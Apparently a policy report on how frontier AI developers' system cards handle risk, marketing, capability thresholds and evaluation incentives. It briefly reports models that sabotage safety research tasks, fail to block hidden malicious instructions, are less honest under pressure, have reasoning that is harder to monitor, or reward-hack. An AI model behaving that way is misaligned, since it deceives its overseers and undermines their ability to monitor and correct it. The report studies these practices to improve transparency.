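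This narrower rule might not change developers' behaviour much, because a plaintiff who could get the same results through discovery would lose little. It would mainly protect developers from suits that lawyers build on public documents before discovery begins. The Year 2000 computer problem was also simpler, because everyone knew the date of the danger and the readers were mostly businesses that could act on a warning. With AI, new dangers appear with each model, and many of the people at risk will never see its card. A permanent shield is harder to defend than the Year 2000 one, which covered statements about a single problem for about three years.

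Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside researchers who test AI systems, rather than special protection for the developer's own card. Developers then couldn't threaten these researchers with lawsuits for honest work. This wouldn't make a company's lawyers less nervous about its card, but staying silent would be less useful because someone else might publish what the company left out.

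Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency, NIST, to run an anonymous database for voluntary reports of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could collect reports of embarrassing near misses that companies would otherwise hide. However, there are far fewer frontier developers than pilots, so readers might easily guess which company had sent a report about an unusually capable model.

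## Do system cards promote the product more than they report its risks?

By page count, the leading developers' system cards are mostly about safety, but they subtly favour the product through comparisons that suit the new model and summaries that are more reassuring than the details they summarise. A company's marketing staff could welcome a long card if it makes the model look good, even though its lawyers may want a shorter one.

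### Why a launch-day card is useful for marketing

Interest in a model peaks on the day it launches. Few journalists or analysts can test a frontier model properly within hours, so the first coverage depends heavily on what the developer has published. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) covered that model's launch a day later for the research firm Futurum. It reported that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in most of OpenAI's own benchmark comparisons, but also that, according to the system card, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

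Some alarming results are good publicity. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a perfect score on ExploitBench alongside results in mathematics and abstract reasoning. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. In the system card, OpenAI treats the same kind of skill as a reason for stricter safeguards, because Astra was its first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Google also advertises this skill. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promoted that model's "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". The skill is a selling point because customers can use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

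But no customer wants a model that lies more often or ignores instructions. If marketing shapes system cards, we would expect developers to be fairly open about dangerous abilities and quieter about bad behaviour.

### What analyses of system cards have found

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models itself. According to Simula, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because Anthropic used internal testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that it doesn't offer to the public.

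Simula's clearest example of favourable presentation was how Anthropic's card reported Mythos 5's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula thought it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They judged Anthropic more informative than either rival about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test material had leaked into the training data.

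Critics also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complained that Anthropic had buried this disclosure deep in the card. The safeguard affected only 0.03% of queries, but the reviewer expected many more customers to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. Disclosing the safeguard thoroughly but in an obscure place may have damaged trust in Anthropic more than a plain statement at the start would have.

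Anthropic was more direct three months later, stating in the summary of its September card that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and might be harder to monitor. OpenAI opened the Astra card with seven main points. Four describe improvements on the previous model, one reports the cybersecurity threshold, one describes new monitoring, and one admits the decline in monitorability. The selection is favourable, but it still includes the most worrying finding about the model's behaviour on the first page.

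Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and asked whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from test result to safety conclusion. The weaker documents gave polished conclusions without stating the decision rule or the test conditions. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o card had a scorecard with an overall risk of "medium", and readers may remember that label long after they forget how the company arrived at it. Samadi preferred OpenAI's card for o1, an early reasoning model, because it warned that further prompting or training could reveal more dangerous abilities than the tests had found. These judgments are one reader's interpretation, not measurements.

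For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. They then had three AI models search for and grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, including leading commercial ones. Developers lost the most points on deception (148 of 200), hallucination, when a model makes things up (124 of 200), and child safety (116 of 200). Weapons and cyberattacks were each worth five points per model, compared with four for those subjects, but neither was among the three largest losses. These results roughly fit the marketing explanation, although many of the 50 models were not at the frontier.

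Grades like these mostly measure whether a developer has covered a subject, not how well. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best performers, at around 80%. But in the 2026 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, an expert panel gave the company a D for information sharing and a D- for risk assessment. xAI's practices may have worsened between the two studies, but a document can also score well on a checklist if it mentions everything and explains little.

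Developers write even less about effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports by developers on their own models for seven kinds of social impact. For each kind, between 50% and 92% of the reports had no information. Developers gain little commercially from measuring these effects, though the effects can also be harder to measure than a model's coding skill.

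### How many pages go to each subject

If each section is counted under its main subject, Anthropic's 212-page September card has 118 pages on safety tests, 40 on general capabilities, 27 on the model's welfare and seven on whether the safeguards against cyberattacks work. The other 20 are introductory pages and appendices. Seven pages is a minimum, because some safety chapters also discuss safeguards. Capabilities take up about a fifth of the card and come last. In the February card for Opus 4.6, capability results took up 30 pages and came before the safety chapters, so the section has grown but become less prominent.

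OpenAI's Astra card has no page numbers, so the fairest comparison between companies uses older documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted the safety pages in three cards from spring 2025. The second-to-last row shows how many pages remain after subtracting them.

| Pages on | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI: o3 and o4-mini | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
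|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 36 | 16 | 8 |
| Other safety tests | 10.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Alignment assessment | 29 | None counted separately | None counted separately |
| Outside tests not counted above | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 46.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **122** | **31.5** | **17** |

General capability results are part of the "everything else" row, which also includes introductions, descriptions of training and any separate discussion of safeguards. They therefore took up at most a ninth of OpenAI's card and at most about two-fifths of each of the others. The share in Anthropic's card was below that limit, because the company also covered subjects such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Anthropic described its main safeguards for Opus 4 in a separate 25-page report.

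Longer system cards did not always make results easier to check. The Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's account of its dangerous-capability tests as highly detailed throughout, and OpenAI's as moderately detailed on biology and cybersecurity. Google's short card was moderately detailed on weapons. But Google had published its test suites for cybersecurity and for evading oversight, and it used a public benchmark for AI research. Outsiders could therefore repeat some of Google's tests, which they cannot do with a private test, however well the developer describes it.

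The later documents have the same limitation. OpenAI gave margins of error for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks and explained where the attacks came from, but it generated the prompts with its own attacking models. A reader can judge whether the method makes sense but can't rerun the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compared with three in the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Topics in the newer report include how an attack might happen, what outside testers did and whether the model recognised the tests. Another five pages cover safeguards.

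### How settings and comparisons can flatter a model

A benchmark score depends on choices that a reader may not notice, such as how long the model can think, which tools it has and how the tester counts refusals. In the well-documented case of Fable 5, Anthropic's filters screened each request. If they flagged one, such as a question about biology, the model either refused it or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

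According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model came 94th. Both figures are accurate, and each describes what some customers would experience. A developer that published only the first would make the product look far more useful than it would be to a biologist whose software didn't send refused questions to Opus 4.8. The average over all of Vals AI's tests would not have revealed the problem, since counting refusals as failures lowered it only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

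Developers can also run a test at several settings and publish the best result. Anthropic corrected its June card to say that Fable 5 had performed best on a simulated business task at "high" effort, not "max". Using the best result can be cautious or flattering. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged dangerous capabilities by the highest score from any checkpoint, which made the company less likely to underestimate the risk. In a table of coding scores, picking the best of several attempts gives the developer an advantage over any rival whose model had only one attempt. Anthropic took most of the rival scores in its September card from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards, so the test conditions may have differed.

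Comparisons with a developer's own older models can mislead too. Suppose two models each fail one safety prompt in ten, independently of each other. If the developer builds a test entirely from prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI built part of its safety testing for Astra around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and its jailbreak test used prompts designed to defeat earlier models. The company acknowledged that it expected the earlier models to score lower on the jailbreak test. It also took half of that test's prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes Astra's own score more credible, but the gap between Astra and the earlier models is less reliable evidence of improved safety.

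### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, explains that Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. The company gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

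Some security experts suspected that the warnings were promotion. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the announcement a marketing stunt. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Marcus, quotes an expert who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear how much humans had helped it. A month later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks. Companies and governments were by then pressing for access to both models, so Anthropic's warnings had at least not deterred customers.

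In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw in software from building an attack that exploits it, two skills that the debate had often mixed together. Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build attacks, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

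Epoch gave two reasons why others had found the models about equal. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and with that much searching, an older model might also have found many of the flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch thought the model's main advantages here were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

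The UK's AI Security Institute had more access to Claude Mythos Preview than most critics. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts at one such simulation, in which no other model had succeeded. However, technology journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replied to criticism that his video about the model had been too alarmist, and estimated a 50% chance that people had overstated its abilities.

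Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and the evidence on building attacks supports this. That evidence doesn't show why Anthropic publicised the abilities so heavily, since an accurate warning can also be an effective advertisement. Anthropic lost some sales by withholding the model, but only until it launched Fable 5 to the public two months later. Advertising a danger is also risky. Within days of the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. There is no proof that the April warnings contributed to that order, but a company thinking only of sales would have had reason to be more careful about alarming officials.

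### Whether capability results belong in a safety document

Defenders of long capability sections say a reader can't judge a model's risks without knowing what it can do. This is clearly right for some results. A model that can work alone for hours on difficult software could also do more damage if someone misused it, and skill at designing proteins may matter for biological weapons. General capability scores also help a developer decide whether its analysis of an older model still applies to a new one, as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5.

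The defence doesn't cover everything, though. Anthropic's September card has about five pages on office, legal and other professional tasks, and its summary says the model can match Fable 5 on some coding tests at roughly half the cost. This information is mainly useful to customers. It does little harm at the back of the card, but it would fit just as well in a launch post.

A more practical defence is that publicity pays for long cards. If a card attracts customers and press coverage, executives have a commercial reason to fund the staff who write it, while a dry safety report might get a smaller budget. This is plausible but hard to test, because developers don't publish what a card costs or how many sales it brings in. The argument also supports funding impressive results more than careful work on the model's faults, since a team that depends on publicity for its budget could struggle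 to justify another month investigating why a model lies.

Separating the two subjects, as Google does with its safety report, would make it easier to see how much work a developer has put into each. Samadi warns that this can backfire if a short, readable model card circulates widely while the evidence stays in a longer report that few people open. An easier improvement would be to list in the summary every important safety test on which the new model did worse than the old one.

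## Do capability thresholds encourage inconclusive findings?

If a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer's own framework may require expensive safeguards or a later launch. This gives the developer a reason to test less, put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, or call a worrying result unclear. Developers have often given poor reasons for thinking that a model was below a threshold. But they have also added safeguards before they had proof that a model needed them, mostly when those safeguards were affordable.

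### What an unclear result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is over a threshold. It can run a test that detects 80% of models over the threshold and never gives a false alarm. If the result is positive, the developer must delay the launch by six weeks to build safeguards.

Under one possible rule, "unclear" counts as below the threshold. A developer that skips the test then launches on time. If it runs the test, it has a 24% chance of a positive result (30% × 80%), so its expected delay is 1.44 weeks (24% × 6), or about ten days.

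Now suppose that "unclear" counts as above the threshold, so the developer has to build the safeguards unless it can show that the model is below it. Skipping the test then guarantees a six-week delay. The expected delay with testing is still only 1.44 weeks, as long as a negative result is enough to clear the model. Testing therefore saves the developer about four and a half weeks on average.

The default rule therefore reverses the incentive to test, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to test well. A weaker test that detects a dangerous model only 40% of the time halves the expected delay to 0.72 weeks under either rule. It also raises from 6% to 18% the chance that the developer launches an over-threshold model without safeguards.

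One remedy is to set a standard for negative results. A model still has about an 8% chance of being over the threshold after a negative result from the stronger test, and about a 20% chance after one from the weaker test. If the rule requires that chance to be below 10%, a developer that uses the weaker test can't clear any model and has to wait six weeks whatever the result.

| Expected delay in weeks | "Unclear" counts as below | "Unclear" counts as above | "Unclear" counts as above, and the remaining chance must be under 10% |
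|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Weaker test | 0.72 | 0.72 | 6 |
| Stronger test | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

Even the strictest rule depends on the developer's starting estimate. If the developer claims that the model had only a 15% chance of being above the threshold before testing, a negative result from the weaker test lowers that to 9.6%, which is low enough to pass. Outsiders would need to see the reasoning behind the starting estimate as well as the test result. If nobody has a good enough test, the rule also delays the 70% of models that are below the threshold.

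The example leaves out other reasons to test. Staff may want to know whether the model is dangerous, and the company needs to measure many of the same abilities to sell the model. Liability can also encourage or discourage testing.

### How chemical companies choose ignorance

Chemical regulation has had this problem for much longer. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner reported that more than 80% of the chemicals then in commerce had no toxicity research. Wagner thought American liability law was partly responsible. People who developed cancer decades after an exposure needed research linking the product to their illness before they could sue. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research, but it could generally avoid liability by doing none, because nobody else was likely to do it. If it looked for a hazard and found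 one, it would be giving plaintiffs evidence.

Regulators created a similar incentive, closer to that of a capability threshold. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argued that environmental laws mostly didn't require companies to assess the harm they might be causing, and penalised them with extra regulation when they did. In effect, the laws treated anything whose harms were unclear as safe. Makers of pesticides and certain new chemicals were exceptions, because they had to carry out prescribed toxicity tests to get their products onto the market or keep them there. A company in that position can't benefit from having no data, although Wagner thought large gaps in knowledge remained even for licensed products.

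Wagner's earlier article also separates uncertainty that a company could resolve by testing from uncertainty that no feasible experiment can resolve. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, a researcher would need three million exposed animals and another three million for comparison. AI testers have a similar problem with biological weapons, since they can't let a real terrorist try to build one with a model's help. A strict default encourages developers to resolve what they can by testing, but it also delays models over uncertainty that developers can do little to resolve.

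The comparison is imperfect because a company can sell a solvent without knowing whether it causes cancer, but an AI developer can hardly sell a model without measuring how well it writes code or answers scientific questions. One would therefore expect fewer missing tests in AI and more weak or badly explained ones. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes companies that reduced or delayed their legal responsibility by controlling the research on their products. Frontier developers have considerable control of a similar kind, since they usually design the tests, choose the thresholds and interpret the results.

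### Conclusions that the results don't support

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the safety reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies published test results and concluded that their models weren't too dangerous, but they usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion, even though the models often scored well on the tests.

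In its account of o3, for example, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have put them over its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was close to losing its usefulness. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. OpenAI may have had a good answer, since written questions can't fully measure laboratory skill, but it didn't say why it believed o3 was below the threshold or what result would have changed its mind.

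Anthropic sometimes changed its reasoning without telling readers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company said that one biology test had become too easy to be used to rule out dangerous abilities. In its next card, for the Claude 4 models, it reported that the models scored below the test's threshold and didn't mention this problem.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, but its tests hadn't shown this.

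In another comparison, on a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored an older Sonnet model at 0.21 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24, while METR had previously scored the older model at 0.51. Anthropic had warned that the scores weren't directly comparable. In a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman questioned Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because the model seemed capable of more than Anthropic had elicited.

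Stein-Perlman described the elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because the companies hadn't published enough for a systematic analysis. The examples are what one would expect if thresholds encouraged inconclusive findings, but hurried or inexperienced testers could make the same mistakes. DeepMind also published its own much higher score, which a company determined to look harmless wouldn't do.

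No company seems to have answered the post directly. Stein-Perlman told a reader that it covered only capability tests because the companies based their safety claims on them. That October, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommended more transparency where companies still disclosed little.

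Later cards are better in some respects. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives a numerical threshold for each of its main biology tests and explains where it came from. It also counts a refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training can't make a capable model look ignorant. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% before this adjustment and 90% after it, against a threshold of 80%. Without the adjustment, OpenAI could have reported a reassuring result that was mostly due to refusals.

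### How Anthropic ruled out a threshold with a survey

The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 explains its reasoning much more fully, but that reasoning relies heavily on judgement. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had built tests to rule this out, assuming that a model that did badly on them couldn't replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 did well on most of them. On one set, for instance, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out, and the model scored 0.61.

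Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 technical employees. The survey asked whether, with three months of improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five, because several had given other answers inconsistent with this one. All five either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, so the company reported the result as 0 out of 16.

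Checking answers that looked inconsistent was reasonable. But Anthropic didn't describe a similar check on the eleven people who had said no, and some of them could have misunderstood the question too. If a company questions only the alarming answers, the result can only become more reassuring. Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would be too many.

One test gave more reason for doubt. Anthropic asked the model to make a piece of code run faster, and equated a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of expert work. The model's best result was 190-fold with the company's standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. Anthropic acknowledged that the tools might be limiting the model more than any lack of ability, and called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

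A company that wanted a conveniently unclear result probably wouldn't have published that second figure. Ruling out the threshold also didn't save Anthropic much work. Crossing it would have required a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written explanation of how the company had reduced the risk from a model with harmful goals. Anthropic met the second requirement with its sabotage report, so it was voluntarily treating an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

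Anthropic's handling of a biology threshold is less reassuring. In one trial, experts used the model to help write a procedure for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had regarded an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model must now be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning.

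The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But users of Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, which was fairly close to the old threshold. Anthropic disclosed the change and gave a plausible reason, that the new figure better represents the difficulties people would face in a real laboratory. But a threshold still restrains a developer less if the developer can move it when its models get close.

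### Stronger safeguards without proof

Anthropic had also acted without proof in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. According to Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the company's policy, Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If "unclear" had counted as below the threshold, the company could have gone without those protections throughout.

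OpenAI has taken similar precautions. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. More recently, Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level, though two of the tests may have become too easy. OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution and accepted that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

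The best evidence against the idea that thresholds encourage inconclusive findings is OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's release in August because it couldn't rule out this level. It also tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet the new requirements. It acted on preliminary results, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

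A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and on expert trials in which Astra broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weaker evidence, because the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

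OpenAI could have argued that the evidence was mixed. In tests by the outside company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. It also failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. A developer that wanted an excuse to choose the lower rating could have given these results more weight than its own experts' findings.

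However, OpenAI could accept the higher rating without much harm to its business. The delays lasted several weeks, and the company launched the model two days after announcing the Critical rating. Customers could also take the rating as a sign that Astra was unusually good at security work. It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done if "Critical" had meant keeping the model off the market for a year.

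OpenAI has been less forthcoming about some other dangers. It judged that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78% on a test of finding real bugs in OpenAI's own research. The company said this was below the relevant threshold, but the accompanying text didn't give the threshold as a number, so readers can't tell from it how close Astra came.

A developer can also avoid an awkward rating by not publishing one. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had promised in May to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. By mid-September, it had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this broke the law. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that its older framework,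 under which it rated Astra Critical, remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project said the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

### Why Anthropic replaced its thresholds

By early 2026, Anthropic was approaching capability thresholds whose requirements it didn't think it could accept. Its policy implied that a model at the next level would need protection from hackers working for foreign governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years, by which time such models might well arrive, without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

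Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models were below those thresholds and that its safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is unusually direct evidence for the threshold incentive because he helped run the policy. The worked example suggests why the pressure grew. If a positive result leads to a pause of one year instead of six weeks, the expected delay from running the stronger test rises from about 1.5 weeks to 12.5 weeks.

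He also thought the old policy relied on a mistaken assumption that a developer would reach a recognisable threshold early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince governments to act. In practice, Anthropic could not show either that the biological risk was low or that it was high, and Karnofsky expected the same to happen with other dangers. He thought that if the company stopped work while the evidence was inconclusive, most people would see it as a false alarm and its rivals would carry on.

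The new policy, which took effect on 24 February, therefore removed most of the penalties for finding a risk. Anthropic turned its more demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, dropped the implied promise to pause, and began publishing risk reports and a list of safety goals. Karnofsky expected staff to find it easier to write honestly about a risk if their conclusion couldn't force the company to stop. He hoped the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews would still motivate people to meet the goals.

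Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. Williams and Freund warned that it had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that pausing is a convincing signal of danger, and that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk while defending the launch won't provoke the same reaction. They also worried that other developers would weaken their promises without adding the new reports.

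But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. Using that exception would have given the company a different reason to be less than truthful, since it would have wanted to argue that its model added little to the existing risk. They concluded it was better to admit the commitment was unrealistic than to leave it in place and not follow it.

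The timing also looks convenient, because Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI research 19 days after launching Opus 4.6, having said that models could well cross the old one in the near future. To reach the new threshold, a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which is roughly the higher of the two old thresholds. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so the company didn't devise the change for Opus 4.6. But he himself explained the change by saying that the approaching thresholds had become a problem.

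Anthropic's August risk report was an early test of whether milder consequences lead to franker findings, and the result was mixed. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk, as Karnofsky would have hoped, but left out how close AI had come to doubling the company's research speed. Under the February policy, crossing that line would mainly have committed Anthropic to pursuing safety goals that it could still revise. But a franker disclosure could still have alarmed governments and helped rivals, so developers may have reasons to stay just below a threshold even when crossing it carries no penalty.

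## Do customers, governments and insurers reward good documentation?

Good documentation could earn a developer larger orders, government contracts or cheaper insurance, but so far these rewards are small or hard to find. Business customers say they worry about AI failures, but there is no public sign that a late or missing model card has lost a developer sales. US agencies now ask vendors for model cards but accept basic ones, and security officials have cared more about testing the models themselves. Most insurers don't yet price AI risk.

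### Whether better cards attract users

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied almost 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half, about 32,000, had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The cards of the 100 most popular models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and 39% of them discussed the model's limitations, compared with 17.4% overall. This doesn't show that good cards attract users. Popularity could just as easily lead to better cards, because a developer with many users has more reason to answer their questions.

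To find out, Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

They uploaded the new cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 47%, while downloads of the comparison models didn't change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by only 2.2%, about as much as in their comparison group.

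Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it can't easily explain why only one batch showed an effect. With so few models, chance is a more likely explanation. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, almost all of it from the second batch. The researchers called for larger trials. The abstract of their journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), doesn't mention the result.

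Even a 12% rise would be well worth 40 minutes of work, but it is weak evidence about corporate purchases. Anyone can download a free model and try it right away, and a short card helps them by explaining what the model does and how to run it. A bank considering Claude or GPT already knows what the model does, can test it on its own data, and will probably negotiate a contract before using it widely. The experiment also took place in 2022, before most companies were buying models like these.

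The added cards were general descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone values safety results in particular. Chae and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt it, since safety content had little to do with popularity there. In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues found that only about 60% of the Hugging Face cards they examined covered the uses a model wasn't suitable for, and about 20% covered how to interpret its workings. If users chose models on this basis, more developers would probably have filled the gaps by then.

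### What business customers say and what they buy

Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. But they also report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Spending might have grown even faster without these concerns, but they haven't stopped companies from buying.

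In another survey they cite, only one in five businesses said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A company without such a system probably has nobody whose job includes reading a 200-page system card.

Two surveys from 2025 give some idea of what buyers look at instead, though both come from venture capital firms that invest in AI companies. The chief information officers whom a16z surveyed gave security and cost more weight relative to accuracy than they had a year earlier. Some used public leaderboards as a first filter and then ran their own tests. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that 11% of its respondents had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Neither firm listed system cards among the main things buyers considered.

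Customers who rarely change provider are unlikely to leave over a card that is three weeks late. They also have few alternatives. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

Large customers can also get information privately. A bank can send a developer a security questionnaire, ask for an independent auditor's report on how the developer protects data, and write data protections into the contract. The developer has good reason to be thorough with a customer who is about to sign, but public safety documentation adds little to the sale. The private documents tend to cover dangers to the customer, such as leaked data, rather than dangers to everyone else.

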